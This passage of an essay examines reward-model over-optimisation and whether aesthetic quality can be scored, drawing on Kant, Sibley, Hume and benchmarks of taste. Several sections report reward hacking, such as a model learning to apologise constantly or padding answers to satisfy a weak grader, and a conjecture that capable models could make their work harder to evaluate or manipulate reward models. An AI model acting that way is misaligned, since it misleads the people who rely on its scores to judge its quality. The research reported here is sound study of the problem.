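Here α sets how fast quality rises at first and β how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. For best-of-n, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, quality peaks at d = 2 and returns to its starting level at d = 4. With reinforcement learning, quality also rises and then falls, but the fall is more gradual. The small reward model's own score keeps climbing well past the peak, so anyone who watched only that score would think training was going well. The team guessed the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully with n up to 60,000.

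Larger reward models and more comparisons made the decline milder. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did hardly better than chance. Gao and colleagues think the decline is mostly extremal failure. But the "true" quality in the experiment was itself a model's score, so the experiment did not measure any difference between that model's preferences and people's. It was also a single overall score, so it can't show which qualities declined.

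Later researchers have found the same rise and fall elsewhere. Direct preference optimisation, which the Olmo 3 team used, has no separate reward model to exploit. Even so, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fits methods of this type well, with GPT-4's preferences standing in for people's. Correcting for the length of answers didn't stop the decline and may have made it worse. Sometimes the exploited flaw is very specific. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The language model kept apologising, and the training run collapsed.

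More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. In their theory, how far a company can safely optimise grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and the achievable gain in quality grows with the square root of that logarithm. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would therefore raise the gain by only about 41%. Their measurements fit this theory well and rule out growth in direct proportion to the data. Nobody has yet repeated the test with human judges.

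Rubrics have the same problem. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on medical rubrics, using a weaker judge for the reward and a stronger one for occasional checks. On separate medical questions, both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's rose to 72%. A consistently strict or lenient judge could explain a constant gap between the scores, but not why one fell while the other rose. In science, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

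In that study, the cheap judge was fooled about qualities that the rubric did list. The most direct evidence about unlisted qualities comes from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which compared training with weak and strong graders. With the weak grader, results on the medical benchmark HealthBench peaked at step 200, and the model had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong grader, results improved until the end of training. However, language-model judges that didn't see the rubric still preferred the original model to the trained one. The trained model's answers were more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate, concise and relevant, as the multitask argument predicts. Human readers might weigh completeness differently.

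### Bigger budgets

One reply is that models keep getting more capable, so there may soon be enough effort for everything. In the worked example, suppose the budget doubles to 20 units and all of it goes to correctness. The value is then √20, or about 4.47, the same as the even split of 10 units gave. With any larger budget, the company is better off than it was at the start, even if nobody works on prose.

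However, the prose has still not recovered, and an even split of the 20 units would have given 6.32. A larger budget improves prose only if some of the increase goes to prose. If prose always gets a fifth of the effort, a budget of 25 units gives it 5, as much as before the company started optimising. But if its share shrinks as the company optimises harder, prose can get worse for years while the model improves overall.

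More capable models also have more qualities to measure. Ten tools can form 45 pairs and a hundred can form 4,950, and many of those pairs should be tested to see whether the model uses one tool's output sensibly in the other. Wang and Huang prove that the scored share of qualities shrinks towards zero if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. Their proof assumes that a fixed fraction of pairs adds a separate quality to measure, which seems too high for very large collections of tools.

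They also conjecture, but haven't proved, that sufficiently capable models would make their own work harder to evaluate, so that extra capability might leave the company worse off. Gao and colleagues found some evidence against this. In their experiments, language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters over-optimised by almost the same amount. But they tested only those two sizes, and warned that the pattern might not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model.

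### Stopping in time

If quality rises before it falls, a company can stop near the peak. Many training programs include a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and in Gao's experiments this penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. The worked example also supports moderation, since taking the first few units of effort from prose does very little harm.

It is hard to know when to stop training because the reward signal doesn't show when quality peaks. In the rubric experiments, the training grader's score was still at or near its highest at the end of every run. Finding the peak requires another measure of quality, and if that measure were easy to obtain, the company would train on it instead.

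This objection is weaker than it looks, because a company needs the better measure only occasionally. In *Rubric Dropout*, the stronger judge cost about 20 times as much as the cheap one, so it was too expensive to use on every answer but affordable every 20 steps. A company could ask a few good editors to read samples at the same intervals. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* offers a check that doesn't require a judge. It compares the probability the model assigns to its own rubric-guided answers with and without the rubric. In all four runs, the gap between the two was smallest within 100 training steps of the true peak in quality.

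Stopping early limits the damage but doesn't improve the neglected quality. It also works only if somebody is checking that quality. Editors who read only for accuracy would stop when accuracy peaked, even if the prose had been declining since the first step.

### Adding the missing qualities

The obvious remedy is to add prose to the metric. If the company could score √c + √p directly, the conflict in the example would disappear. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that even an incomplete target can work if people keep revising it to include the attributes that matter most at each point.

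Their guarantee holds only if the machine doesn't waste resources, meaning that it lowers an unmentioned attribute only to gain something on the target. Without this condition, the safest choice is to switch the machine off immediately. The machine must also change things slowly enough for people to react, and people must be able to see changes in the attributes that the current target omits. For prose, somebody has to notice that a quality is declining before it can be added to the metric, and benchmarks of correctness won't show the decline. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a machine that holds every unmentioned attribute constant. Any gain on the target would then be a real gain, but it is hard to hold constant a long list of qualities that nobody has written down.

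A company also can't list every quality it wants to reward. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares rewards to employment contracts, which leave things out because covering every case is impossible or too expensive. Even when designers know what they want, current techniques can't always turn it into a reward. The paper concludes that designers should expect a permanent gap between the reward and their real aims, and plan for it.

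Companies can still narrow the gap by retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing a training run of length d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd log k to the final quality. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that retraining slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains each round. Yang and colleagues tried a cheaper method, ignoring a random part of each rubric at every step so that no single criterion always earned a reward. In science, when they dropped about half the criteria, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak instead of 21.5.

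Adding prose to the metric also requires a score for prose, which will be a proxy too. If the company used sentence length, for example, it would shift effort from correctness and good prose to producing longer sentences.

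## The case that aesthetic judgement cannot be reduced to a score

Some philosophers think that no proxy for prose quality, however good, could replace aesthetic judgement. People who say this often conflate three claims: that no rule decides what is beautiful, that no single scale ranks all works from worst to best, and that nobody can judge a work without experiencing it. Each claim rests on different arguments and has different consequences for a reward model.

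### Kant on beauty without proof

Immanuel Kant, in *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), separated the beautiful from the merely agreeable. Someone who says Canary wine is agreeable will happily accept the correction that it is agreeable "to me", but someone who calls a building beautiful won't, because they are claiming that everyone else should agree, not predicting that they will. A person can call a poem beautiful while expecting most readers to dislike it, and will then think that those readers lack taste.

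Yet nobody can prove the claim. If a reader doesn't enjoy a poem, the poet may cite famous critics and show that it obeys all their rules. The reader will sooner suppose that the rules are wrong or don't apply than find the poem beautiful. Kant compares this reader to a diner who hears that a dish contains only things he likes, but still has to taste it to judge it. Praise from a hundred people may make the reader doubt their own taste, but it can't make them enjoy the poem either.

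Kant therefore has to explain what entitles anyone to ask for agreement. He argues that pleasure in beauty comes from the imagination and the understanding working freely together, with no concept to direct them. Everyone needs these two powers to know anything, so a pleasure that depends only on them should be open to everyone. This is probably the weakest step in the theory, because even if all people have both powers, the same poem may not set them working well in everyone. Kant adds that people often mistake a private liking for a judgement of beauty, which would explain why they disagree but also makes the theory very hard to test.

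Kant distinguishes calling a particular tulip beautiful, which is a judgement of taste, from saying "All tulips are beautiful", which generalises from many such judgements. A reward model's score is at best a generalisation of that kind. It may correctly predict what people will like, but it is not a judgement of taste in Kant's sense.

### Why no list of features is enough

Frank Sibley's *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959) made the claim about rules more precise. Anyone with normal eyes, ears and intelligence can notice that a painting uses pale colours or that a poem has a regular metre, but it takes taste to notice that the painting is delicate or the poem tightly knit. These aesthetic qualities depend on the plainer features. A vase, for example, is delicate because of its colour and curve. But Sibley argues that no list of plainer features, however long, guarantees that a thing is delicate.

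Sibley contrasts delicacy with intelligence, which has no fixed definition either. Playing chess well and following complicated instructions each count only in favour of intelligence, and with enough such signs nobody can deny that a person is intelligent. But a picture with every feature typical of delicate pictures may still be insipid, and a regular metre can strengthen one poem and make another monotonous. Describing the features more precisely wouldn't help, because the exact shade that makes one picture succeed can spoil another. Sibley accepts that rules can exclude an aesthetic quality. For example, a painting that consists only of pale blue and grey bars on a fawn ground can't be garish.

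If features don't prove that a work is good, why do critics spend so much time describing them? Arnold Isenberg offered an explanation in 1949, using a critic's remark that the outline of the figures in El Greco's *The Burial of Count Orgaz* rises and falls like a wave. The remark can't prove that the painting is good, since plenty of bad drawings have wavy outlines. But a reader who looks at the painting with the remark in mind sees a particular shape that the words don't fully describe, and judges the painting by what they see. Isenberg claimed that no purely descriptive fact about a work could assure people in advance that they would like it more. Sibley quotes this claim and finds it highly questionable. It does seem too strong as a claim about liking, since people who love sea stories often like a novel better for being set at sea.

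The opposing view came from Monroe Beardsley, who thought that critics could infer their verdicts from general principles. Avci (2022) explains in *On the Defensibility of Aesthetic Judgments* that Beardsley counted three qualities as merits in any work of art: unity, complexity and intensity. A critic might fault a play that covers thirty years because it lacks unity. Beardsley treated these principles as tendencies and allowed that more specific merits vary from work to work. Exact perspective, for example, improves a Rembrandt etching but would make a Cézanne still life worse.

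Beardsley's three merits resemble a short rubric, and like many rubrics they require some of the ability that a rubric is meant to replace. "Unified" is on Sibley's list of words that take taste to apply, so a judge who can tell whether a play is unified already has some taste.

Gunjal and colleagues found that question-specific rubrics beat general criteria, and that one overall rating beat adding up the weights. Both results fit Isenberg's account, in which a criterion works by directing attention. However, the experiments were in medicine and science, where there are other possible explanations.

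Rubrics may also be better at finding faults than at recognising excellence. In *Why Aesthetic Value Judgements Cannot Be Justified* (2009), Tomáš Kulka argues for a conclusion he himself rejects, and in doing so limits Sibley's thesis to words of praise. If the first three minutes of a play repeat unchanged for two hours, the play is boring, and nobody needs to see it to know that. Kulka even defines kitsch with three conditions: it shows a subject loaded with stock emotion, viewers recognise the subject instantly, and the work adds little to what they already associate with it. He argues that there are no such rules for making masterpieces, because if there were, somebody would have published them and the book would have sold widely. His argument therefore gives some support to a company that wants only to rid its model of clichés.

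### Learning what nobody can state

A reward model learns from examples instead of following a list someone wrote, and Sibley thinks people learn words such as "graceful" from examples too. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, held that much human skill is like this. He wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell", pointing out that people recognise a face among thousands without being able to explain how. This kind of knowledge was then a serious obstacle to automation, because programmers had to spell out every step. Programs that learn from examples have largely removed the obstacle, and computers now routinely recognise faces.

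Sibley's argument doesn't rule out such a program. He holds that aesthetic qualities depend on plainer features, so an exact copy of a delicate vase must also be delicate. Kulka points out that a complete description therefore determines the aesthetic qualities. The full text of a poem is a complete description of it, and a reward model receives the full text. Some mathematical function from complete texts to aesthetic qualities must then exist, at least if readers and their culture stay fixed. Sibley's argument shows that this function isn't a short list of general features. Experiments are needed to find out whether training can approximate it well.

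Sibley imagined a man who works much like a reward model. The man has no taste and is anxious to hide it, so he studies what other people say and works out generalisations "by inductive procedures". He often gives the right answer. But Sibley thinks that the man is guessing, that a slight change in the object could ruin his calculations at any time, and that anyone could fool him with a false explanation.

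Kulka reports that the philosopher Eddy Zemach thought a snob without taste could sort delicate objects from coarse ones, much as a colour-blind physicist can identify red objects by measuring the light they reflect. Kulka replies that the snob, unlike the physicist, has no law to rely on. He gives the example of three well-balanced paintings, a scene by Gentile Bellini, a portrait by Alexej von Jawlensky and a still life by Georges Braque, which he says have nothing in common except their balance.

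That reply seems to go too far. If balanced pictures had nothing else in common, it would be hard to see how anyone could learn the word "balanced" from examples and apply it to new pictures. Sibley thinks people can do this because they have natural responses to build on. Children skip to lively music and stare at sunsets before they know any aesthetic words. A reward model may lack such responses, but it learns from the choices of people who have them.

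Small changes pose a more serious difficulty for scores. Kulka notes that somebody could wreck the *Mona Lisa* by altering the mouth and eyes while leaving more than 99% of the picture as it was. One wrong word can ruin a short poem, and a reward model that judged by general resemblance would give the damaged version nearly the same score. In *Do Multimodal Large Language Models Have Good Taste?*, Yao and Qiu ran a test of roughly this kind, using 50 pairs of abstract pictures from a 1979 psychological test. One picture in each pair contains deliberate design faults. Adults in the original study chose the better picture about 70% of the time. Five small open models managed between 45% and 54%, about what guessing would achieve. Changing the wording of the question moved one of them from 36% to 63%. None of the five had more than 8 billion parameters, so the results are a poor guide to today's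 best systems, but the same method would work well for testing current reward models.

Training makes the difficulty worse, because a language model that learns to raise a reward model's score is in effect searching for outputs that the reward model scores too highly. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a small reward model's score kept rising after quality had begun to fall. This error looks very much like the one Sibley's man makes when he is taken in.

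Reward models also offer a way to test Kulka's point about cookery books. If a reward model could reliably recognise a masterpiece, a company could generate a million poems, keep the highest-scoring one, and so have the recipe that Kulka says is impossible. If this worked, it would refute Kulka, but a failure would be hard to interpret, since the million poems might not include a masterpiece.

### One number for every work

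A reward model gives each output a number, so for any two outputs, either one scores higher or they tie. Kulka's most extreme argument is that aesthetic merits don't allow such comparisons. He considers two Picasso prints of bullfighting scenes, made in the same year with the same technique and in the same size. Each harmonises different elements, so on this argument nobody has a rational basis for calling one more harmonious than the other. Kulka finds this conclusion scandalous and invites others to refute it.

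The argument is surely wrong, because some works are obviously better than others. David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), remarked that anyone who thought John Ogilby as good a poet as Milton might as well call a molehill as high as a mountain. A more moderate view is that only some pairs of works have a definite order.

Ruth Chang developed a view of this kind in 2002 by asking whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Neither seems more creative than the other, but they don't seem exactly equal either. If they were, a slightly more creative Mozart would be more creative than Michelangelo, and it isn't clear that he would be. Chang argues that the two can still be compared. Mozart was plainly more creative than Talentlessi, her name for a hopeless painter. A series of painters, each a little more creative than the last, could lead from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo, and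 it is hard to believe that one small step would make comparison with Mozart impossible. Chang concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

Companies could look for parity in the comparisons they already collect. Suppose judges split evenly between two essays, A and B, so the Bradley-Terry model gives both the same score. An editor then repairs a clumsy sentence in A, and 95% of judges prefer the repaired version to the original. The repaired essay must score 2.94 (the natural logarithm of 19) above A, and so also above B. The model therefore predicts that 95% of judges will prefer it to B. But if A and B are good in quite different ways, one better sentence may hardly matter, and the split might be 52 to 48. No set of scores can fit all three results. The psychologist Amos Tversky described the same pattern in 1972 using holidays.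 A person torn between Paris and Rome will always choose Paris plus a dollar over Paris alone, but the extra dollar won't settle the choice between Paris and Rome.

Some philosophers, notably John Broome, think that such cases show only that "better" is a vague word, like "bald", and that no fourth relation is needed. The two explanations have much the same consequence for choosing between models, because on either one a single number is more precise than the judgement behind it.

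A company can avoid false precision by keeping several scores. Suppose essay A gets 8 for clarity and 4 for rhythm, B gets 4 and 8, and any weight for clarity between 40% and 60% is reasonable. With a weight of 40%, A scores 5.6 and B scores 6.4, and with 60% the totals are reversed. The company could then call one essay better than another only if its total is higher under every reasonable weighting. By that rule, raising both of A's scores by 0.2 wouldn't make it better than B, as Chang would expect, but an essay with 9 for clarity and 8 for rhythm would be better than both.

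This works for choosing between finished outputs, but reinforcement learning normally needs one number for each response, so somebody has to choose the weights. If the weights favour A's kind of essay even slightly, training may push every essay towards that kind, even though neither kind is better.

Reward modelling requires less than a universal ranking. The usual loss compares only responses to the same prompt, so training never involves judging whether a sonnet is better than a slide. Kulka's own solution, which he only sketches, is to compare a work with other versions the artist might have made. Comparing two drafts of one answer comes close to that. The scores are easiest to defend for near-variants and become harder to defend as the outputs differ more in style.

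### Whose verdict sets the standard?

Hume thought that beauty lies in people's feelings and that the rules of art are only observations about what has pleased them. He still thought some people's feelings were better evidence than others'. His standard of taste is the "joint verdict" of judges who have good sense, delicate feeling, practice, experience comparing works, and no prejudice.

Hume illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a barrel, and one detects a hint of leather, the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the barrel is emptied and an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom, which proves that both men noticed something real. Judgements in Yao and Qiu's test can also be checked, because somebody put the design faults there on purpose. Judgements of a poem usually can't be checked this way, so one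 objection is that people can identify good judges only by already knowing which poems are good.

Hume replies that whether a critic has practice and is free from prejudice is a question of fact, which people can argue about like any other. He also relies on how long admiration for a work lasts. Fashion can make a bad poet popular for a while, but Homer pleased audiences in Athens and Rome and still pleased readers in Paris and London two thousand years later.

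Hume is the most helpful of these philosophers to people who want to measure taste. A company that picks its judges carefully and counts their choices roughly follows his advice. But ordinary pairwise comparison doesn't meet his conditions. Hume wants judges to read a work more than once, because florid beauty pleases at first but soon loses its appeal. A paid rater with a queue of answers has little reason to read any of them twice, and a thumbs-up records a first impression. Hume also relies on whether a work is still admired after centuries, which a company can't find out before it releases a model.

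Hume also accepts that good judges can differ without either being at fault. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and no standard can determine which preference is right. Averaging the three might favour a writer the reader would not choose at any of those ages. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu went much further and argued that taste follows social class. Whether or not he is right, only experiments can establish how closely qualified judges agree.

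### Prediction without experience

Kant would reject even a panel's unanimous verdict on a poem as a substitute for reading it oneself. He describes a young poet who won't let the public or his friends persuade him that his poem is bad. The poet changes his mind only later, once practice has sharpened his judgement. If taste requires first-hand experience, a reward model that has none isn't exercising taste, however well it predicts people's preferences.

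Its predictions can still be useful. Sibley says that his man without taste would have no more reason to choose graceful things for himself than a deaf man has to avoid noisy places. But a deaf landlord has a good reason to keep a building quiet for the tenants, and a noise meter would help. A company choosing a model for its users is in the landlord's position. It needs to know what those users would value after reading the outputs, and a prediction can help even if the computer doesn't enjoy poetry.

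The comparison also shows the limits of prediction. Engineers can check a noise meter against a physical quantity, but they can check a reward model only against more human readings. If a language model starts to write in a new way, people's past choices may be a poor guide to its quality. A reward model trained on current opinion will tend to give the young poet a low score, as the public would. That score will usually be right, since few young poets are great, but an original writer would also score low until human judges had come to like the work.

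A prediction also leaves out much of what people do to share their judgements with one another. The designer Celine Nguyen describes the political philosopher Hannah Arendt's reading of Kant, in which people who judge something beautiful imagine how others would respond and prepare to defend their view. They can't force agreement with a proof and can only "woo the consent of everyone else". Sibley says critics do this by pointing to details, trying one metaphor after another, asking how a picture would look with a lighter yellow, repeating themselves and gesturing. They succeed when the other person comes to see what they see.

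A bare score can't persuade anyone in this way. A tester who thinks a new model's prose has gone flat can show a colleague two paragraphs and point to the dull sentences. The colleague may disagree, but they are then discussing the prose. This argument applies to scores and not to machines in general, because a language model can also write criticism. If its remarks help a reader see something in a poem, they have done what Isenberg and Sibley think criticism is for.

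Sibley (2001), in *Aesthetic and Non‐Aesthetic*, separates verdicts, which only evaluate, from aesthetic judgements, such as that a line is graceful. A click on the better of two answers is a verdict, so a company that collects only clicks learns which answer won but not which qualities, such as grace or dullness, decided it. Surge also asks poets for comments, which keeps some of that information.

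### Coming to want the score

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen writes about how scores affect the people who use them. In what he calls value capture, people with rich and subtle values enter a setting that offers a simplified version of those values, usually a number, and the simplified version takes over their thinking. For example, someone might buy a fitness tracker to become healthier and end up caring about the step count, or a scholar who wanted to understand something might end up wanting citations.

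Value capture differs from Goodhart's law. Suppose a company's staff care about good writing and measure it by their model's win rate, or how often readers prefer its answers. Under Goodhart's law, the win rate stops tracking good writing, but the staff still want good writing and would be dismayed to find the model winning by padding its answers. With value capture, a high win rate becomes what they mean by good writing. That would undermine remedies for over-optimisation, such as stopping early or adding a missing quality to the metric, because they depend on somebody still noticing when the prose gets worse.

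In Nguyen's account of the harm, institutions need numbers that make sense to people far from where they were recorded, so they remove whatever only an insider would understand. The resulting numbers are useful for comparing departments or products, but are a poor guide to any one person's life or work. People normally adjust their values as they find out what suits them. Those who take their values from an institution's metric give up much of that freedom, because the metric changes only when the institution changes it.

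The best reply is that people don't form their unmeasured values in isolation. They take them from employers, friends and fashion, and some of those values are bad. The finance reviewers who were far kinder to a paper under a Nobel laureate's name would have judged better with a simpler standard that ignored names. Whether capture does harm therefore depends on what the score replaces. Nguyen's work on games also suggests that capture is avoidable. Chess players badly want to win during a game, then stop caring when it ends. Staff could treat a win rate the same way if they regularly read outputs without seeing the scores.

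Nguyen can answer that a job, unlike a game, doesn't end, and that pay and promotion may depend on the number. This seems right, but it is unclear how often metrics change what people want. Some of his evidence comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who interviewed people at American law schools about a magazine's rankings. Schools changed how they spent money and chose students in order to rise. This is good evidence that rankings change behaviour, but weaker evidence that they change values, since a dean can try to improve a school's ranking while privately thinking the rankings absurd.

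## Do good judges agree enough to set a standard?

Hume's qualified judges, like the poets and designers whom AI companies pay, can set a standard only if their verdicts largely agree. People who think taste is measurable expect careful judges to agree once they have corrected their mistakes, while those who think no score can replace aesthetic judgement expect some disagreement to remain even then.

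### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, tests whether models can judge AI safety research proposals. Nobody can check a proposal's quality before the research is done, so the team used experienced researchers' preferences as the answer key.

The team started with 93 proposals that professional researchers had written for Anthropic's fellows. The model Claude Opus 4.6 generated questions that might have prompted them, the team added more, and 45 remained after filtering. For each question, the model wrote 80 new proposals. Automated graders and an AI agent, with some human guidance, cut these to three, favouring the ones that most resembled the human-written proposals.

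Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the resulting 135 proposals. For each question, four of them scored the three proposals from 1 (a typical language model's idea) to 5 (worthy of an experienced full-time researcher) and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

People who have just discussed something tend to agree, so Baig and colleagues measured agreement only between researchers in different pairs. Before the discussions, these researchers preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement was 68% for judgements made after discussion and with strong confidence.

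The rise to 68% took both steps. Agreement was 49% with discussion alone and 59% with only the filter for strong confidence. The 68% comes from only 65 comparisons, so the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower.

Agreement rose by about another 15 points when the team kept only pairs in which a researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. The final benchmark uses these pairs, most of which combine proposals for different questions. One proposal appeared in 40 of the 166 eligible pairs, so the team limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92.

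The team estimates that other researchers agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so the team drew a score for each proposal from researchers in the opposing pair and checked which was higher. A stricter method, which counts only cases where one other researcher scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 of the 92 pairs.

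The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the benchmark's answers 60% of the time. Nearly all the others scored about the same as guessing, including Claude Opus 5 at 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 48%. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the ranking isn't very reliable.

The rubric had an instruction for both researchers and models not to dwell on how well a proposal answered its question. The models did so anyway, which explains part of the gap. On pairs that answered different questions, where this error matters less, Fable 5 scored 69% and researchers scored 76%. On the 18 pairs that shared a question, Fable 5 scored 31%. The study predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so newer models may do better.

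### What the filter removes

The 77% figure covers only a small, selected part of the researchers' judgements. After discussion, the team could make 353 comparisons between proposals for the same question. Only 65 involved strong confidence, and fewer than 20 of those also had a two-point gap. When confidence was weak or medium, agreement was no better than chance.

The filter also gives more influence to confident people. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 answers, that researcher and two others supplied 79 between them, and four supplied none. The benchmark therefore mainly records what three people felt sure about, although the others' scores helped to check the answers.

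The team also recorded the discussions and sorted the causes of disagreement. In about a third of cases, someone had misread a proposal or didn't know of earlier work, or both partners found the text confusing. Discussion can fix these problems. Another 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings, which only experiments can resolve. In 21% of cases, the researchers weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently, and more discussion may not change that. Each side's prediction is therefore partly right.

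A benchmark made of clear cases can show that a model makes gross errors, but not how well it handles close calls. Companies mostly face close calls, because two candidate versions of the same model tend to write alike. Keeping only clear cases may also remove the most original proposals, which could easily divide researchers who trained in the same small community.

In the benchmark's defence, a test needs an answer key, and it would be unfair to mark a model wrong for rejecting an answer that half the experts also reject. A company could instead use the disputed pairs to test how well a model predicts the experts' split. A model would then score well for predicting an even split on pairs that divided the experts evenly.

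### Three experts who almost always agreed

Chance AI, a company that builds tools for judging images, got nearly perfect agreement among three experts in a pilot benchmark called TasteBench. The experts compared 250 pairs of items from visual art, branding, books and technology, and were unanimous on 247. But *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a program could score very well on the benchmark without any taste.

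The better item usually came first in each pair, so a program that always picked the first item would score 0.956. Many file names also contained a hint about which item was good, and a program that read only the file names would score 0.912. The team then shuffled the order and tested five models, which still scored between 0.948 and 0.972. All five judged every pair correctly except in visual art, so most of the pairs were probably too easy.

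Wu and colleagues propose five controls:

- Use only experts' choices as the answers, never clicks or other signs of popularity.
- Keep a pair only if at least three experts judged it and at least 60% of them agreed.
- Randomise which item comes first, and check that always picking the first scores about half.
- Remove hints from file names.
- Report each field separately, and treat a field where every model gets full marks as unmeasured.

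The third control works. Randomising the order of 107 of the pairs cut the score for always picking the first item from 0.916 to 0.495. The second control is more doubtful, and the team admits that it may discard contested taste. It discarded nothing in the pilot, because the pairs had already been chosen so that one item was plainly worse.

An agreement rate means little unless we know roughly how different the items were. Three experts who agree on 99% of easy pairs don't necessarily have more similar standards than ten researchers who agree on 53% of hard pairs.

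### A reliable average of people who disagree

When individuals disagree, a company can still average their ratings. Thomas, Patnaik and colleagues (2026) collected more than 21,000 ratings of 215 plant-based foods for *TASTEBENCH*, which is unrelated to Chance AI's project. Ordinary consumers rated how similar each food was to the meat or dairy product it imitates.

The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is

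α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance).

For numerical ratings, disagreement is usually the average squared difference between two ratings. Observed disagreement is calculated from ratings of the same food, and chance disagreement from ratings drawn from the whole collection. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when ratings are unrelated to the food. The panel's alpha was 0.077, which means that disagreement among people who tasted the same food was about 92% of what chance would predict.

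Yet the panel's average was reliable, with a split-half reliability of 0.825. To calculate this, researchers divide a panel into two random halves, average the ratings in each, and measure how closely the two sets of averages match. A perfect match scores 1.

Both figures can be true because errors cancel. Suppose each rating contains a little information about the food and a lot of noise. If a single rating has reliability r, the average of n ratings has reliability

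nr / (1 + (n − 1)r),

which psychologists call the Spearman-Brown formula. If r is 0.077, ten ratings give about 0.45 and fifty give about 0.81. Each food had at least 100 ratings, so fifty is roughly half a panel, and the prediction is close to the measured figure.

A typical panellist ranked two foods in the same order as the rest of the panel 65% of the time, and the average of five panellists did so 72.5% of the time. The best computer model reached 68.3%, about as good as two panellists. If judgements of prose are as noisy as these, a handful of staff trying out a new model will mostly report their own quirks, and a company would need dozens of readers. Prose could also be harder to judge than food, because the panellists all had the same target, such as the taste of beef, while readers of a poem have none.

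### The style nobody ranks first

A reliable average can also hide two groups with opposite tastes. Suppose two groups of equal size on a panel score three styles of writing out of 10.

| | Style A | Style B | Style C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| Group 2 | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| Average | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6 |

Style C is bland, and nobody ranks it first, but it has the highest average. This result is also reliable, since two random halves of a thousand-member panel would almost always both give C the highest average. Alpha for such a panel would be about 0.01, even lower than for the food panel. A panel can therefore have low agreement and a dependable average either because its judges share a taste but are noisy, or because they are consistent but have different tastes.

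Pairwise comparison avoids the problem here, but it can fail once there are more than two groups. With two groups, every pair of styles divides the panel evenly, so the Bradley-Terry model would give all three styles the same score. But if there were a third group with its own favourite style, and each group gave its favourite 9, the other groups' favourites 2 and the bland style 6, the bland style would beat each of the others in two comparisons out of three. Training a model on those choices would push all its writing towards the bland style, which is one cause of homogenisation.

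The bland style may still be the right choice if the company can offer only one, because a score of 6 from everybody is arguably better than 9 from half the users and 2 from the rest.

### Experts and general readers

Real readers seem to divide roughly this way. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative writing programmes, and 516 college-educated general readers. Both groups compared pairs of short passages, one written by a person and the other by an AI model, without knowing which was which. The passages in each pair imitated the same well-known author, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie.

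At first the models worked only from instructions and samples of the author's work. The experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases, according to *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a second paper on the experiment. But general readers chose the AI passage for its quality 50% to 62% of the time, depending on the model.

The experts also agreed with one another much more than the general readers did. Agreement was measured with kappa, which, like alpha, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On quality, kappa was 0.41 for experts and 0.08 for general readers. If both passages are equally likely to win, these figures mean that two experts make the same choice about 70% of the time and two general readers about 54%. The experts' 70% is close to the 68% for confident safety researchers after discussion.

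General readers mostly explained their choices in terms of flow, clarity and whether a passage was easy to follow. Experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and sentence structure. When the team fine-tuned ChatGPT on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI passage in 62% of cases and agreed with one another even more, so they weren't simply loyal to human writing. The models dated from 2024. The experts had written the human passages themselves, but nobody judged their own.

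Results for poetry are similar, at least for general readers. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Brian Porter and Edouard Machery found that non-experts rated AI poems above famous poets' work for qualities such as rhythm and beauty. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), Chen, Zhu and Zheng reanalysed the ratings from 230 readers who didn't know who had written each poem, and confirmed that the AI poems scored higher. Porter and Machery suspect that readers preferred the AI poems because they were easier to understand.

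Editors appear to value different qualities in poems than non-experts do. *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (2025), by Sawicki, Grzes and colleagues, judged the quality of 90 poems by where they had been published. The best ranking by non-experts correlated with that measure at only 0.38, where 1 would be a perfect match. Claude 3 Opus reached 0.87, so a model can match editors' taste much better than non-experts do, unless some of the poems were in its training data.

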